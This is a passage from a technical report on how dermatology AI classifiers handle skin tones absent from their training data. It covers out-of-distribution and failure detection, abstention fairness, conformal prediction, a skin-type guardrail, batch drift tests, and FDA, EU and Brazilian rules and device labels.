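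On balance, the ink results are a weak reason to expect detectors to miss an unseen skin tone. A change in skin tone covers a wide area, which favours detection by distance scores. The scanner results also support this, and Kim and colleagues found that scans including early network layers flagged dark skin slightly more readily than light. If detectors do fail, variable lighting and training that suppresses colour seem more likely causes than a mismatch with the colour of the lesion.

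To test the roles of area and colour, researchers could recolour 1%, 10%, 50% and then all of the healthy skin in the same photographs, using several shades of brown and soft edges to avoid artificial boundaries. If area matters most, detection should improve as the recoloured share grows, whatever the shade. If similarity to the lesion's colour matters, medium brown should remain easier to detect than very dark brown even when all the healthy skin has changed.

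## Do the flagged images include the wrong diagnoses, and who is refused?

A detector could flag every photograph of an unseen skin type and still prevent few misdiagnoses, because many of the flagged diagnoses may be right. Failure detection is the task of identifying wrong diagnoses, whether or not the image is OOD. The AUROC for failure detection is the probability that a random misdiagnosed image gets a higher score than a random correctly diagnosed one.

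A score can be much better at detecting wrong diagnoses than at detecting unfamiliar diseases. In the tests by Shakir and colleagues, maximum probability was no better than chance at detecting DDI photographs of unfamiliar diseases. On Brazilian smartphone photographs of familiar diseases, a recalibrated version of the same score detected wrong diagnoses with an AUROC of 69.5%. The two tests used different photographs, so it would be fairer to compare the tasks on the same set.

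### The ruler experiment

Anthony and Kamnitsas made that comparison in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*. They used 90% of 1,403 skin images without rulers to train networks to distinguish moles from other lesions, and 250 images with rulers as the OOD set. The table gives AUROCs as percentages.

| Score | ResNet18, OOD detection | ResNet18, failure detection | VGG16, OOD detection | VGG16, failure detection |
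|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 49.3 | 64.0 | 51.9 | 62.0 |
| ODIN, tuned on OOD images | 64.6 | 58.6 | 52.0 | 62.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance, early layer | 76.9 | 62.1 | 72.5 | 57.8 |
| Multi-branch Mahalanobis, first branch | 80.7 | 61.7 | 73.8 | 56.8 |

The Mahalanobis distance was much better than maximum probability at detecting rulers but slightly worse at detecting errors. On ResNet18, the 1.9-point gap in failure detection is too small to mean much with a few hundred images. But the distance was also worse on VGG16, and the gap was much larger on breast ultrasound images with annotations, where the distance scored 52.7% for failure detection on ResNet18 and maximum probability scored 66.3%.

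This makes sense if the two scores measure different things. A ruler in the photo makes the image unusual but may leave the lesion easy to classify. A melanoma that looks like an ordinary mole can be close to the training data and still be misdiagnosed. Confidence falls near the decision boundary, where mistakes are more likely.

Neither score was good at finding errors. At a failure-detection AUROC of 64%, a threshold that refuses 5% of correct diagnoses would catch only about 13% of wrong ones, by the rough conversion used earlier. Some wrong diagnoses also have very high confidence scores. When Young and colleagues ranked a melanoma network's predictions on 100 images by confidence, the eighth most confident was wrong. Training with the gambler's loss, which lets a network abstain, didn't improve the selection of which predictions to keep.

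### Right only because of the ruler

Anthony and Kamnitsas also made a copy of each image in which they covered the ruler with pixels from elsewhere in the image and smoothed the edges. They compared the network's diagnoses of the two versions to see whether the ruler had changed the result. In some cases the ruler led the network to a diagnosis as confident as those it made on familiar images. They suggest that a ruler can resemble a pattern of light and dark that the network learned to associate with a diagnosis.

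Suppose a melanoma without a ruler has a logit gap of −1, so the network gives "not a mole" a probability of 27% and gets the diagnosis wrong. If a ruler adds 3 to the gap, the probability rises to 88% and the diagnosis is right. In a failure-detection test, this is a correct, confident prediction that the system should keep. But the same ruler beside a mole with a gap of −1 would produce a wrong diagnosis with the same 88% confidence.

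Keeping only the more confident predictions raised accuracy, but it also raised the share of ruler images that the network got right only because of the ruler. Failure-detection results can therefore make a classifier look more dependable than it is. Dark skin could have a similar effect, because a classifier that treats dark pigment as a sign of cancer would diagnose some melanomas correctly for the wrong reason.

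### Using both scores in sequence

Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend combining the two scores because each detects some images that the other misses. Their system first discards images with an unusual Mahalanobis distance, then discards the remaining images with low confidence. On VGG16, filtering by confidence alone improved accuracy but left about the same proportion of ruler images. Filtering by distance alone removed more ruler images, but predictions on the remaining images could be less accurate than on the full set. Using both gave more accurate predictions and left fewer ruler images.

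Combining the scores leads to more refusals, which add up as they do across the branches of multi-branch Mahalanobis. If each score refuses 25% of familiar images and the two are independent, together they refuse 44%. The combined system also refused more images than either score alone in the experiment, so some of its advantage may come from classifying fewer images. Comparing all three systems at the same total refusal rate would show whether it does.

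Refusals can also rise sharply in a new population. Shakir and colleagues combined confidence, entropy, energy and one other uncertainty measure into a single score, and set its threshold using familiar images. The system kept 32.4% of new images from the familiar sources, with 97.9% accuracy, but only 11.5% of the Brazilian smartphone photographs, with 93.0% accuracy. A looser threshold kept 34.3% of the Brazilian photographs, but accuracy dropped to 87.3%. The extra refusals can't be attributed to skin type, because the camera and the mix of diseases had also changed and the researchers had no usable skin-tone labels.

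### How many correct diagnoses does each caught error cost?

Suppose a classifier misdiagnoses 60 of 200 patients with dark skin. A skin-tone detector flags 120 of the 200, regardless of whether the diagnosis is right. An error detector flags 50, including 30 of the misdiagnosed patients.

| | Skin-tone detector | Error detector |
|---|---|---|
| Patients refused | 120 | 50 |
| Wrong diagnoses removed | 36 | 30 |
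| Correct diagnoses refused | 84 | 20 |
| Wrong diagnoses remaining | 24 | 30 |
| Accuracy for patients who get an answer | 70% | 80% |

The skin-tone detector removes more errors only because it refuses more patients. Refusing 120 patients at random would remove as many errors on average, and accuracy among the remaining patients stays at 70%. Yet if the detector's threshold flagged 5% of light-skinned patients, its AUROC for detecting dark skin would be about 91%, which would look excellent in an OOD benchmark.

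Which detector is better for patients depends on how accurately clinicians diagnose the patients referred to them. If clinicians diagnose every referred patient correctly, 24 wrong diagnoses remain with the skin-tone detector and 30 with the error detector. If clinicians get 20% of referred patients wrong, the totals are 48 and 40. The error detector leaves fewer wrong diagnoses once clinicians' error rate exceeds about 9%. This assumes that clinicians do equally well on both groups of referrals, but the lesions that a classifier gets wrong may be harder for people too.

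A skin-tone detector can still be useful across a whole clinic. If the example also includes 800 light-skinned patients, the classifier might misdiagnose 10% of them and the detector might flag 5%, again regardless of whether the diagnosis is correct. Then 25% of the flagged patients have a wrong diagnosis, compared with 12% of the others. Flagged patients are more likely to come from the group with more errors, but the flags don't help find the misdiagnosed patients within that group.

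### Is it fairer to refuse or to answer?

A sensitive detector denies the tool to patients whom dermatology AI already serves poorly. In the example above, 60% of dark-skinned patients would have to wait for a clinician, compared with 5% of light-skinned patients. With an insensitive detector, nearly everyone gets an answer, but it is wrong for 30% of dark-skinned patients and 10% of light-skinned patients.

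There is a mathematical argument for allowing refusals. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Schreuder and Chzhen that a classifier forced to decide every case can't always satisfy certain fairness criteria, such as equalised odds, which requires the same error rates in every group. Abstaining may make such a criterion achievable, but a group that the system mostly refuses benefits little from equal error rates among the patients who get an answer.

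The legal argument is more favourable to showing the prediction. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) considers systems that withhold uncertain predictions from a human decision-maker. It argues that a single uncertainty threshold for everyone could be indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. The rule is neutral on its face, but under-represented groups may trigger it more often, and then face longer waits and less consistent decisions. An organization would have to show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, which is harder if less discriminatory alternatives exist. The paper lists recalibration, thresholds set for each group, and showing the prediction with a warning as alternatives.

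Their examples are loans and reoffending, where the human knows no more about the future than the model. A dermatologist can examine the patient or take a biopsy, so referral has a clearer benefit. Sargeant and colleagues also doubt that an uncertainty threshold is *direct* discrimination, because uncertainty is only loosely related to any protected group, but that reasoning looks weaker for an OOD score that mainly responds to skin colour.

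Showing the prediction with a warning keeps the information available, but people may ignore the warning or override the model in biased ways. Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) interviewed four clinicians for *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, and two of them, a neuroradiologist and a neurologist, suggested hiding low-confidence predictions in some clinical situations.

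### Does abstention widen accuracy gaps?

Refusing low-confidence cases often widens the accuracy gap between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. They chose groups for which a misleading cue fails, such as patients with fluid around the lungs but no chest tube or other support device. As the models refused more cases, average accuracy improved on every dataset, but the worst-off groups gained less or lost accuracy. On one text task, refusing half of all cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. On a set of face photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell.

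To explain this, Jones and colleagues give each prediction a margin, which equals its confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. If the system answers only when confidence is at least τ, then

accuracy among answered cases = P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)]

Suppose the margins in each group follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and τ is 1.

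| Accuracy before refusals | Share refused | Accuracy among answered cases | Wrong answers per 100 patients, before | Wrong answers per 100 patients, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 48% | 96% | 16 | 2 |
| 60% | 67% | 68% | 40 | 11 |
| 23% | 56% | 9% | 77 | 40 |

The gap between the first two groups grows from 24 to 27 points. In the last group, accuracy falls because most of the confident predictions are wrong. The 23% is DeepDerm's sensitivity for cancers on skin types V–VI, so refusing low-confidence cases could plausibly lower it among patients who still get an answer. But the number of wrong answers falls in every row. Whether abstention helps a group therefore depends partly on whether we count errors among answered cases or all patients, and on what happens to the patients it refuses.

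The medical evidence is more limited. *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography* (2021) found that performance gaps between racial groups tended to grow as a model rejected more of the uncertain cases, even though overall performance improved. Outside medicine, *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) reports that abstaining on uncertain cases lowered the false-negative rate for white men but raised it for other groups.

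Jones and colleagues propose making accuracy more equal across groups before adding abstention. When they trained with group DRO, a method that gives more weight to the group with the highest loss, abstention improved accuracy in every group. Group DRO requires group labels during training, so it can't directly help a skin type that the training set lacks.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) may not always work even for groups that are present in the training data. *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis* (2023) applied it to skin lesions from ISIC 2019. Group DRO may have slightly improved performance, but the uncertainty estimates still weren't fair across the two patient groups. Balancing the training data narrowed the accuracy gap between the groups when the system filtered out few predictions, but reduced accuracy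 for both.

### Would a separate threshold for each skin type help?

Developers could equalize refusal rates by giving each skin type its own threshold. If the skin-tone detector in the earlier example flagged 5% of dark-skinned patients instead of 60%, it would refuse only 10 of the 200. But it would then catch only about three of the 60 errors.

Developers could instead aim for equal accuracy among the patients the system diagnoses. The skin-tone detector can't achieve this at any threshold, because accuracy on dark skin stays at 70% however many patients it refuses. The error detector could raise accuracy further by refusing more patients. A threshold changes how many patients the system refuses but not how it ranks them, so a separate threshold for one skin type only helps if the scores separate right diagnoses from wrong ones within that type.

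### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers an alternative to refusing. The system returns a list of possible diagnoses, and makes the list longer when it is less certain. A developer first takes n labelled images that the classifier hasn't trained on, called the calibration set. In a simple version, each image's score is 1 minus the probability given to its correct diagnosis. To include the correct diagnosis at least 1 − α of the time, the developer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes as the threshold the one at position

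k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 99 images and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th score is 0.85, the system lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. For a patient with probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, it would list the first two.

The guarantee holds on average over all patients if new patients come from the same population as the calibration set. It could therefore hold even if coverage, the share of lists that include the correct diagnosis, were, for example, 93% on light skin and 70% on dark skin. Calibrating each skin type separately extends the guarantee to each one.

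Lu and colleagues tested separate calibration for each skin type on Fitzpatrick17k, with 114 skin conditions. At a 90% coverage target, it reduced their measure of coverage gaps between skin types only from 0.026 to 0.024, while their measure of gaps in list length rose from 3.5 to 9.7. The lists were longest for types I and VI. The researchers see this as an accurate reflection of greater uncertainty, and note that type VI made up only about 4% of the images. But a long list may be little more useful to a clinician than a refusal.

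Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested how such lists affect people's decisions. They had 600 online participants identify occupations from photographs, occupations from short biographies, or emotions from recorded speech. Some got no help, while others got lists calibrated for everyone together or separately for each group. On all three tasks, separate calibration made the benefit more unequal between groups. For photographs of older people, for example, lists calibrated together raised the odds of a correct answer by 8%, while separately calibrated lists lowered them by 9%, though neither change was statistically significant alone.

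The likely reason is list length, because longer lists help people less. Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend making the average length equal across groups. In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion on four datasets, using language models in place of human participants. The models' results matched those of the human trials on which method was less fair, but not on the size of the difference. Liu and colleagues advise against calibrating by demographic group and suggest grouping diagnoses of similar difficulty instead.

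These results support measuring decisions as well as coverage, but equal list lengths carry a risk in medicine. If the classifier is worse on dark skin, giving every patient a list of three diagnoses will leave out the correct one more often for dark-skinned patients. Omitting melanoma could do more harm than listing a few extra conditions. The participants were also choosing a single answer in a quick online task, whereas a dermatologist can respond to a long list by ordering a biopsy.

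Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tilted Mondrian* that equal coverage can also hide failures within a skin type. Suppose 10% of the lesions on skin types V–VI are on palms, soles or under nails, where melanoma on dark skin tends to appear. Coverage could be only 45% at those sites and 95% elsewhere, and still average 90%. Their method adjusts the scores within such smaller groups while keeping the guarantee for the larger one. Paxton and colleagues' earlier comparison of three and six groups suggests that broad skin-tone categories can hide gaps in the same way.

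For an unseen skin type, the main obstacle is the lack of calibration images. With a 90% target and eight images, the threshold would have to be the ninth score, but there are only eight. The system can then keep its guarantee only by listing every diagnosis. If it uses a threshold calibrated on lighter skin, the guarantee no longer applies. When Shakir and colleagues moved from familiar sources to the Brazilian photographs, coverage fell from 90.4% to 84.2%, even though the average list grew from 1.56 to 1.89 of the four possible diagnoses.

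## Would checking skin type directly, or testing many images together, work better?

A general OOD score responds to skin colour only if the network's features happen to preserve it. Developers can instead build a separate classifier that recognizes skin type. They can also compare a batch of recent images with images from the training distribution, which can reveal a shift too small to detect in any single photograph.

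### A classifier that checks skin type

Bouzon and colleagues built a check they call a guardrail, which runs before a diagnostic tool. The guardrail sorts each photograph into skin types I–IV or V–VI and flags types V–VI, on the assumption that nobody has validated the diagnostic tool on them.

The software first finds a patch of healthy skin. SAM3, a model that outlines whatever a text prompt names, outlines the "skin" and then the "mole", and the software subtracts the mole from the skin. It then finds the largest square, from 32 to 256 pixels wide, that fits in the remaining area. If the square fits in several places, the software takes the one nearest the centre of the photograph's bottom-left quarter, because the lesion is usually in the middle of the photograph.

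A neural network then turns the patch into a list of 128 numbers with a total length of 1. The lists are therefore points on a sphere, and a small angle between two points means that the network treats the patches as similar. The training loss, ArcFace, comes from face recognition. With two groups, the loss for one patch is

L = −ln( exp(s · cos(θ + m)) / [exp(s · cos(θ + m)) + exp(s · cos φ)] )

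where θ is the angle between the patch and a learned direction for its correct group, φ is the angle to the other group's direction, s is 64 and m is a margin of 28.6°.

Suppose a patch is 40° from its own group and 60° from the other. Without the margin, the network would give the correct group a probability of almost 100% and have nothing left to learn from the patch. The margin makes the loss treat the 40° as 68.6°, which is more than 60°, so the probability drops to about 0.02% and training keeps moving the patch closer to its group. But a margin of 90° was too large, and lowered the best network's balanced accuracy from 85% to 79% in preliminary tests.

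In the last step, the researchers divided each group's training patches into 20 clusters and stored the most central patch of each as a prototype. A new patch gets the majority label of its five nearest prototypes. The clinician can look at those five prototypes and judge whether the match makes sense, which they can't do with an OOD score alone.

### How well did the check work?

The researchers trained five networks on four-fifths of the DDI photographs and tested their combined predictions on the remaining fifth. They compared the results with those of another neural network and a rule based on ITA. The figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from the others.

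| Method | Types I–IV correct | Types V–VI correct | Balanced accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype matching | 94.3% | 82.2% | 88% (81–94%) |
| VGG-16 network | about 93% | 71.1% | 82% (74–88%) |
| ITA rule | 52.9% | about 73% | 63% (55–71%) |

Flagging 82.2% of dark-skin images and 5.7% of the others corresponds to an AUROC of about 96%, by the rough conversion used earlier. In the earlier example of 1,000 clinic patients, 50 of whom had an unseen skin type, this check would flag about 41 of the 50, compared with about 30 for the detector with an AUROC of 91%. It would also needlessly flag about 54 of the other 950 patients.

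The test was small, though. The percentages imply about 45 dark-skin images, of which the check recognized 37, so the 82.2% has a 95% interval of roughly 69% to 91%. The check recognized only five more dark-skin images than VGG-16 did. Bouzon and colleagues split the photographs at random and don't mention keeping each patient's photographs together, so some patients may appear in both the training and test sets, which would make the task easier.

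All the photographs came from Stanford clinics, so a different camera or dimmer lighting could lower the accuracy. The prompt "mole" may also work badly for a widespread rash, where the software could mistake diseased skin for healthy skin. Finding healthy skin matters because a network trained on whole photographs matched them by the rulers and ink they contained. The researchers show this with example matches and give no accuracy figure for the version without segmentation, so it is unclear how much segmentation helps.

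### What does a direct check require, and what does it miss?

The skin-type check recognizes types V and VI because its training data included about 160 photographs of them, while the diagnostic classifier's training data included none. A general OOD detector has to work without examples of the group it should flag, so the comparison between it and the skin-type check is unequal.

This requirement may be easy to meet. To train a diagnostic classifier on dark skin, a developer needs images of many diseases with reliable diagnoses, often from biopsies. A skin-type check needs only patches of healthy skin labeled by skin type. A developer could therefore build the check long before collecting enough diagnosed cases to make the classifier safe on dark skin.

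A direct check of skin type detects only that kind of shift. Hong and colleagues list seven kinds of change that can make a medical image OOD: the type of scan, the body area, the viewing angle, the image quality, the clinic's procedures, the disease and the patient group. A skin-type check covers part of the change in patient group. It would accept a blurred photograph of a rare tumour on light skin, so a developer would still need other detectors.

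The boundary between types IV and V is also fixed in advance. If the classifier were trained only on types I and II, the check would let the unseen types III and IV through. If the developer later added dark skin to the training data, the check would still reject patients whom the classifier could now diagnose. The check also doesn't account for whether a diagnosis is likely to be right, so it has the same drawbacks as the skin-tone detector in the previous section. Bouzon and colleagues didn't connect their check to a diagnostic classifier, so it's unknown how many wrong diagnoses it would prevent.

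A simpler option is to make the clinician enter the patient's skin type before the software gives a result. This takes a few seconds, avoids the effects of lighting and needs no training images. Clinicians can enter the wrong type, but they see the patient in person, and entering it reminds them to consider skin type just before they see the result. The case for an automatic check is stronger for software that the public uses at home, since users may not know their skin type. However, SAM3 might run too slowly on a phone, and the researchers plan to train a smaller model to replace it.

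### Testing many images together

A detector that is nearly useless on one image can still notice a change in a clinic's patients. As in the earlier conversion, suppose OOD scores have a standard deviation of 1 and images from a new population score d higher on average. If a share π of the recent images comes from the new population, the average recent score rises by πd. The average of n scores has a standard error of 1/√n, so the rise, measured in standard errors, is

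z = π · d · √n

An AUROC of 57% corresponds to d ≈ 0.249. For a batch of 200 images, all from the new population, z is 0.249 × √200, or about 3.5. An alarm that goes off by chance in 5% of batches would detect this shift about 97% of the time. Applied to single images at the same false-alarm rate, the detector catches only 8% of those from the new population.

Mixing in familiar patients makes detection much harder. If only one image in ten comes from the new population, the rise in the average is a tenth as large, so the test needs 100 times as many images. The table shows how many images it takes to reach z = 3, where the same alarm would detect the shift about 91% of the time.

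| AUROC on single images | All images from the new population | One in ten from the new population |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 145 | 14,500 |
| 80% | 7 | 640 |
| 91% | 3 | 250 |

A clinic that photographs 1,000 patients a month would need over 14 months to collect 14,500 images. The calculation also assumes that the developer knows the average familiar score exactly. If that average comes from m images, the formula becomes

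z = π · d / √(1/n + 1/m)

With 1,000 familiar images, if one in ten recent images comes from the new population, z can't exceed 0.8, however many recent images arrive. The familiar images should also be ones the classifier didn't train on, because a network often scores its own training images as more normal than similar images it hasn't seen. Otherwise the alarm could go off even when nothing has changed.

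A batch test this sensitive would also respond to many changes other than skin type. The average in the last example moves by only 0.025 standard deviations, and a new lamp or a software update on the clinic's camera could easily move it more. An alarm that compares this month with last month would never go off at a clinic that has always had 10% dark-skinned patients, so the test has to compare the clinic's images with images like the training data.

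Averages can also hide a shift. In an earlier example, dark skin made malignant predictions more confident and benign ones less confident. If half the scores rise by one standard deviation and half fall by one, the average doesn't change, but the scores are more spread out. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can notice this. It measures

D = max over t of |F_new(t) − F_familiar(t)|

where F(t) is the share of images scoring at or below t. In this example, D is about 10 percentage points. With 200 recent images and a much larger familiar set, chance alone produces a gap above 9.6 points only 5% of the time, so the test would probably detect the shift more often than not.

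A batch can also reveal changes that an OOD score misses. The developer can train a small classifier on image features to tell recent images from familiar ones, then test it on held-out images. If it does better than chance, the two sets differ. This could help when the features contain a difference that distance scores miss, as they did in Tran's experiment. But the developer needs a batch of new images to train the classifier, so it can't protect the first patients.

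### What kind of change set off the alarm?

An alarm is more useful if it also shows whether the patients' diseases or the images' appearance changed. One way is to test the classifier's outputs and its features separately. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 10% of familiar lesions are malignant. It should then call 17% of lesions malignant. In a recent batch it calls 24% malignant. If only the disease mix had changed, the share p of malignant lesions would satisfy

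0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.24

which gives p = 20%.

The developer can test this explanation by giving the familiar malignant images more weight, so that they make up 20% of the total, and comparing the features again. If the features match those of the recent batch, a change in disease rates is enough to explain the alarm. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed, or new diseases have appeared. A new skin type would often change both the images and the disease rates, since melanoma is much rarer on dark skin. The features alone wouldn't show whether a new skin type or a different camera had changed the images.

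Running the skin-type check on the whole batch would give a more specific answer. With the error rates from DDI, the check should flag 5.7% of images when no patients have dark skin and about 13.4% when one in ten does. Detecting that difference at three standard errors takes about 83 images, compared with 14,500 for the detector with an AUROC of 57%. This estimate holds only if the check has the same error rates in the new clinic. If dimmer lighting raised its false-flag rate to 13.4%, the result would look the same as if one patient in ten had dark skin.

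### Why doesn't a batch alarm protect the individual patient?

A batch alarm goes off after the patients in the batch have received their results, and it doesn't identify which patients came from the new population. In the example with 14,500 images, 1,450 patients with an unseen skin type would get a diagnosis before the alarm. If 5% of these 1,450 patients had skin cancer and the classifier had DeepDerm's 23% sensitivity on types V–VI, it would miss about 56 of the 73 cancers.

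The clinic could recall those patients only by identifying them, which again requires a skin-type label or a check on each image. Smaller batches give earlier warnings but miss small shifts. Frequent testing also adds false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would go off by chance two or three times a year.

A batch test is better suited to showing the developer that the classifier is being used on patients it wasn't built for. The developer can then collect diagnoses for some of those patients, measure the classifier's accuracy on them, and restrict or retrain it. A patient in the clinic today needs a check on their own photograph, or a clinician who knows the classifier's limits.

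### What do regulators ask for?

Regulators mostly ask for tests on different patient groups, clear labelling and monitoring after sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. According to MedTech Dive's summary, manufacturers should measure performance across subgroups, describe each dataset's limitations and plan to monitor the device after sale, because a change in the patient population can affect a model. The monitoring plan could include tests on batches of images.

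The landing page for the FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) marks it as non-binding and "not for implementation". The FDA put the final version on its second-tier priority list for fiscal year 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October 2026 that it had moved to the top tier for fiscal year 2027, so the guidance was still a draft then.

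Binding US rules require manufacturers of some skin devices to test them on a representative range of skin types and analyse the results by subgroup. The FDA order containing these rules, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (Federal Register, 2026), took effect in April 2026. It covers software that helps dermatologists and similarly trained doctors assess lesions they already find suspicious. For lesions likely to spread, sensitivity must be at least 90% unless the manufacturer can justify a lower figure. The label must describe the patients whose data trained the algorithm and name any groups for whom the device may not work as expected or has not been validated.

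The order also requires surveillance after sale unless the FDA decides that the earlier data are sufficient. This partly responds to an advisory panel that met in July 2022. Most of its members thought the FDA needed more evidence from real-world use before relaxing the approval process for these devices, but the agency disagreed. According to the FDA's record of the discussion, the panel unanimously supported including all skin types in studies. It would let a study go ahead without some types, but worried that companies might lose the motivation to collect data on darker skin once a product was on sale.

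These rules don't require the software to check each patient's skin type. A manufacturer can comply by writing "not validated on types V–VI" on the label, but the clinician then has to remember it, whereas an automatic check would enforce it. The order also doesn't cover general screening, triage, or tools for the public, where users are less likely to know about such limits.

According to Bouzon and colleagues, Brazil's 2022 resolution RDC 657 requires manufacturers to monitor how an algorithm behaves and allows the regulator to suspend it if its performance is irregular. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the data behind high-risk systems, including many medical devices, to be sufficiently representative of the people the system is for. The instructions must also give performance for specific groups where appropriate. The articles setting out these duties don't mention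 skin type, and the act originally applied them to medical devices only from August 2027.

### What do device labels say about skin type?

DermaSensor, which the FDA authorized in January 2024, shows how such a label can work. It is a handheld device meant to help doctors who aren't dermatologists decide whether to refer patients aged 40 or over. It shines light on a lesion and analyses the spectrum that comes back, so its results don't carry over directly to photograph classifiers.

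The FDA's review summary, which the software company Innolitics reproduced as *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc. · QZS · Jan 12, 2024 · General, Plastic Surgery*, includes a limitation for skin types IV–VI. It warns that there are fewer data on how well the device detects melanoma in these patients, and that doctors should base referral decisions for suspicious pigmented lesions mainly on their own clinical concern. Doctors who follow this limitation in effect give the device less weight for these patients, without any out-of-distribution detector.

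The caution reflects the training data, in which only 8 of more than 1,000 patients were known to have type V skin and 3 to have type VI, although skin type was unknown for about a third. In the main clinical study, 128 of 1,005 participants had type V or VI skin, but there were only 12 melanomas or severely atypical moles across types IV–VI. The device caught 10 of them, and primary care doctors without it caught 8. The device's 83% detection rate has a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 95%, so the study can't rule out a serious weakness on these skin types.

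The results for all skin cancers are more reassuring. OncoTherapy Network reports a 2023 analysis in which sensitivity was 96% on types I–III and 92% on types IV–VI, with 48 cancers in the darker group. Neither result covers palms, soles or the skin under nails, because the main study excluded those sites. The device is therefore untested where melanoma on dark skin tends to appear. The label lists this limit separately from the one on skin type.

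A device that helps doctors overall can still make some of their decisions worse. In a study of pigmented lesions, according to Innolitics' copy, doctors' sensitivity for melanoma rose from 68.8% to 75.4% overall after they saw the device's result, but fell from 72.7% to 57.8% on type IV skin. The type IV figures come from only two lesions, so the drop could easily be due to chance, but it shows why regulators should look at doctors' decisions as well as the device's own accuracy.

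The FDA required DermaSensor's manufacturer to test the device further in groups representative of the US population, including those with few melanomas in the earlier studies, according to Practical Dermatology's *FDA Gives Nod to Marketing DermaSensor for Skin Lesion Evaluation*. To estimate a sensitivity of 85% to within 10 percentage points, the follow-up study would need about 49 melanomas. The main study found 12 melanomas or severely atypical moles among 276 participants with skin types IV–VI, so at that rate the follow-up would need about 1,100 such participants.

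Some recent skin devices have no rule that mentions skin type. In May 2026, the FDA authorized DeepView AI, which analyses images of burns to find tissue unlikely to heal within 21 days (FDA, 2026). The FDA's order requires the label to name groups for whom the device may not perform as expected, and the manufacturer must analyse results by relevant risk factors. But the order doesn't list skin type among those factors or require the label to describe the patients in the training data. A doctor using the device on dark skin may therefore not be able to tell from the label whether the training set included dark skin.
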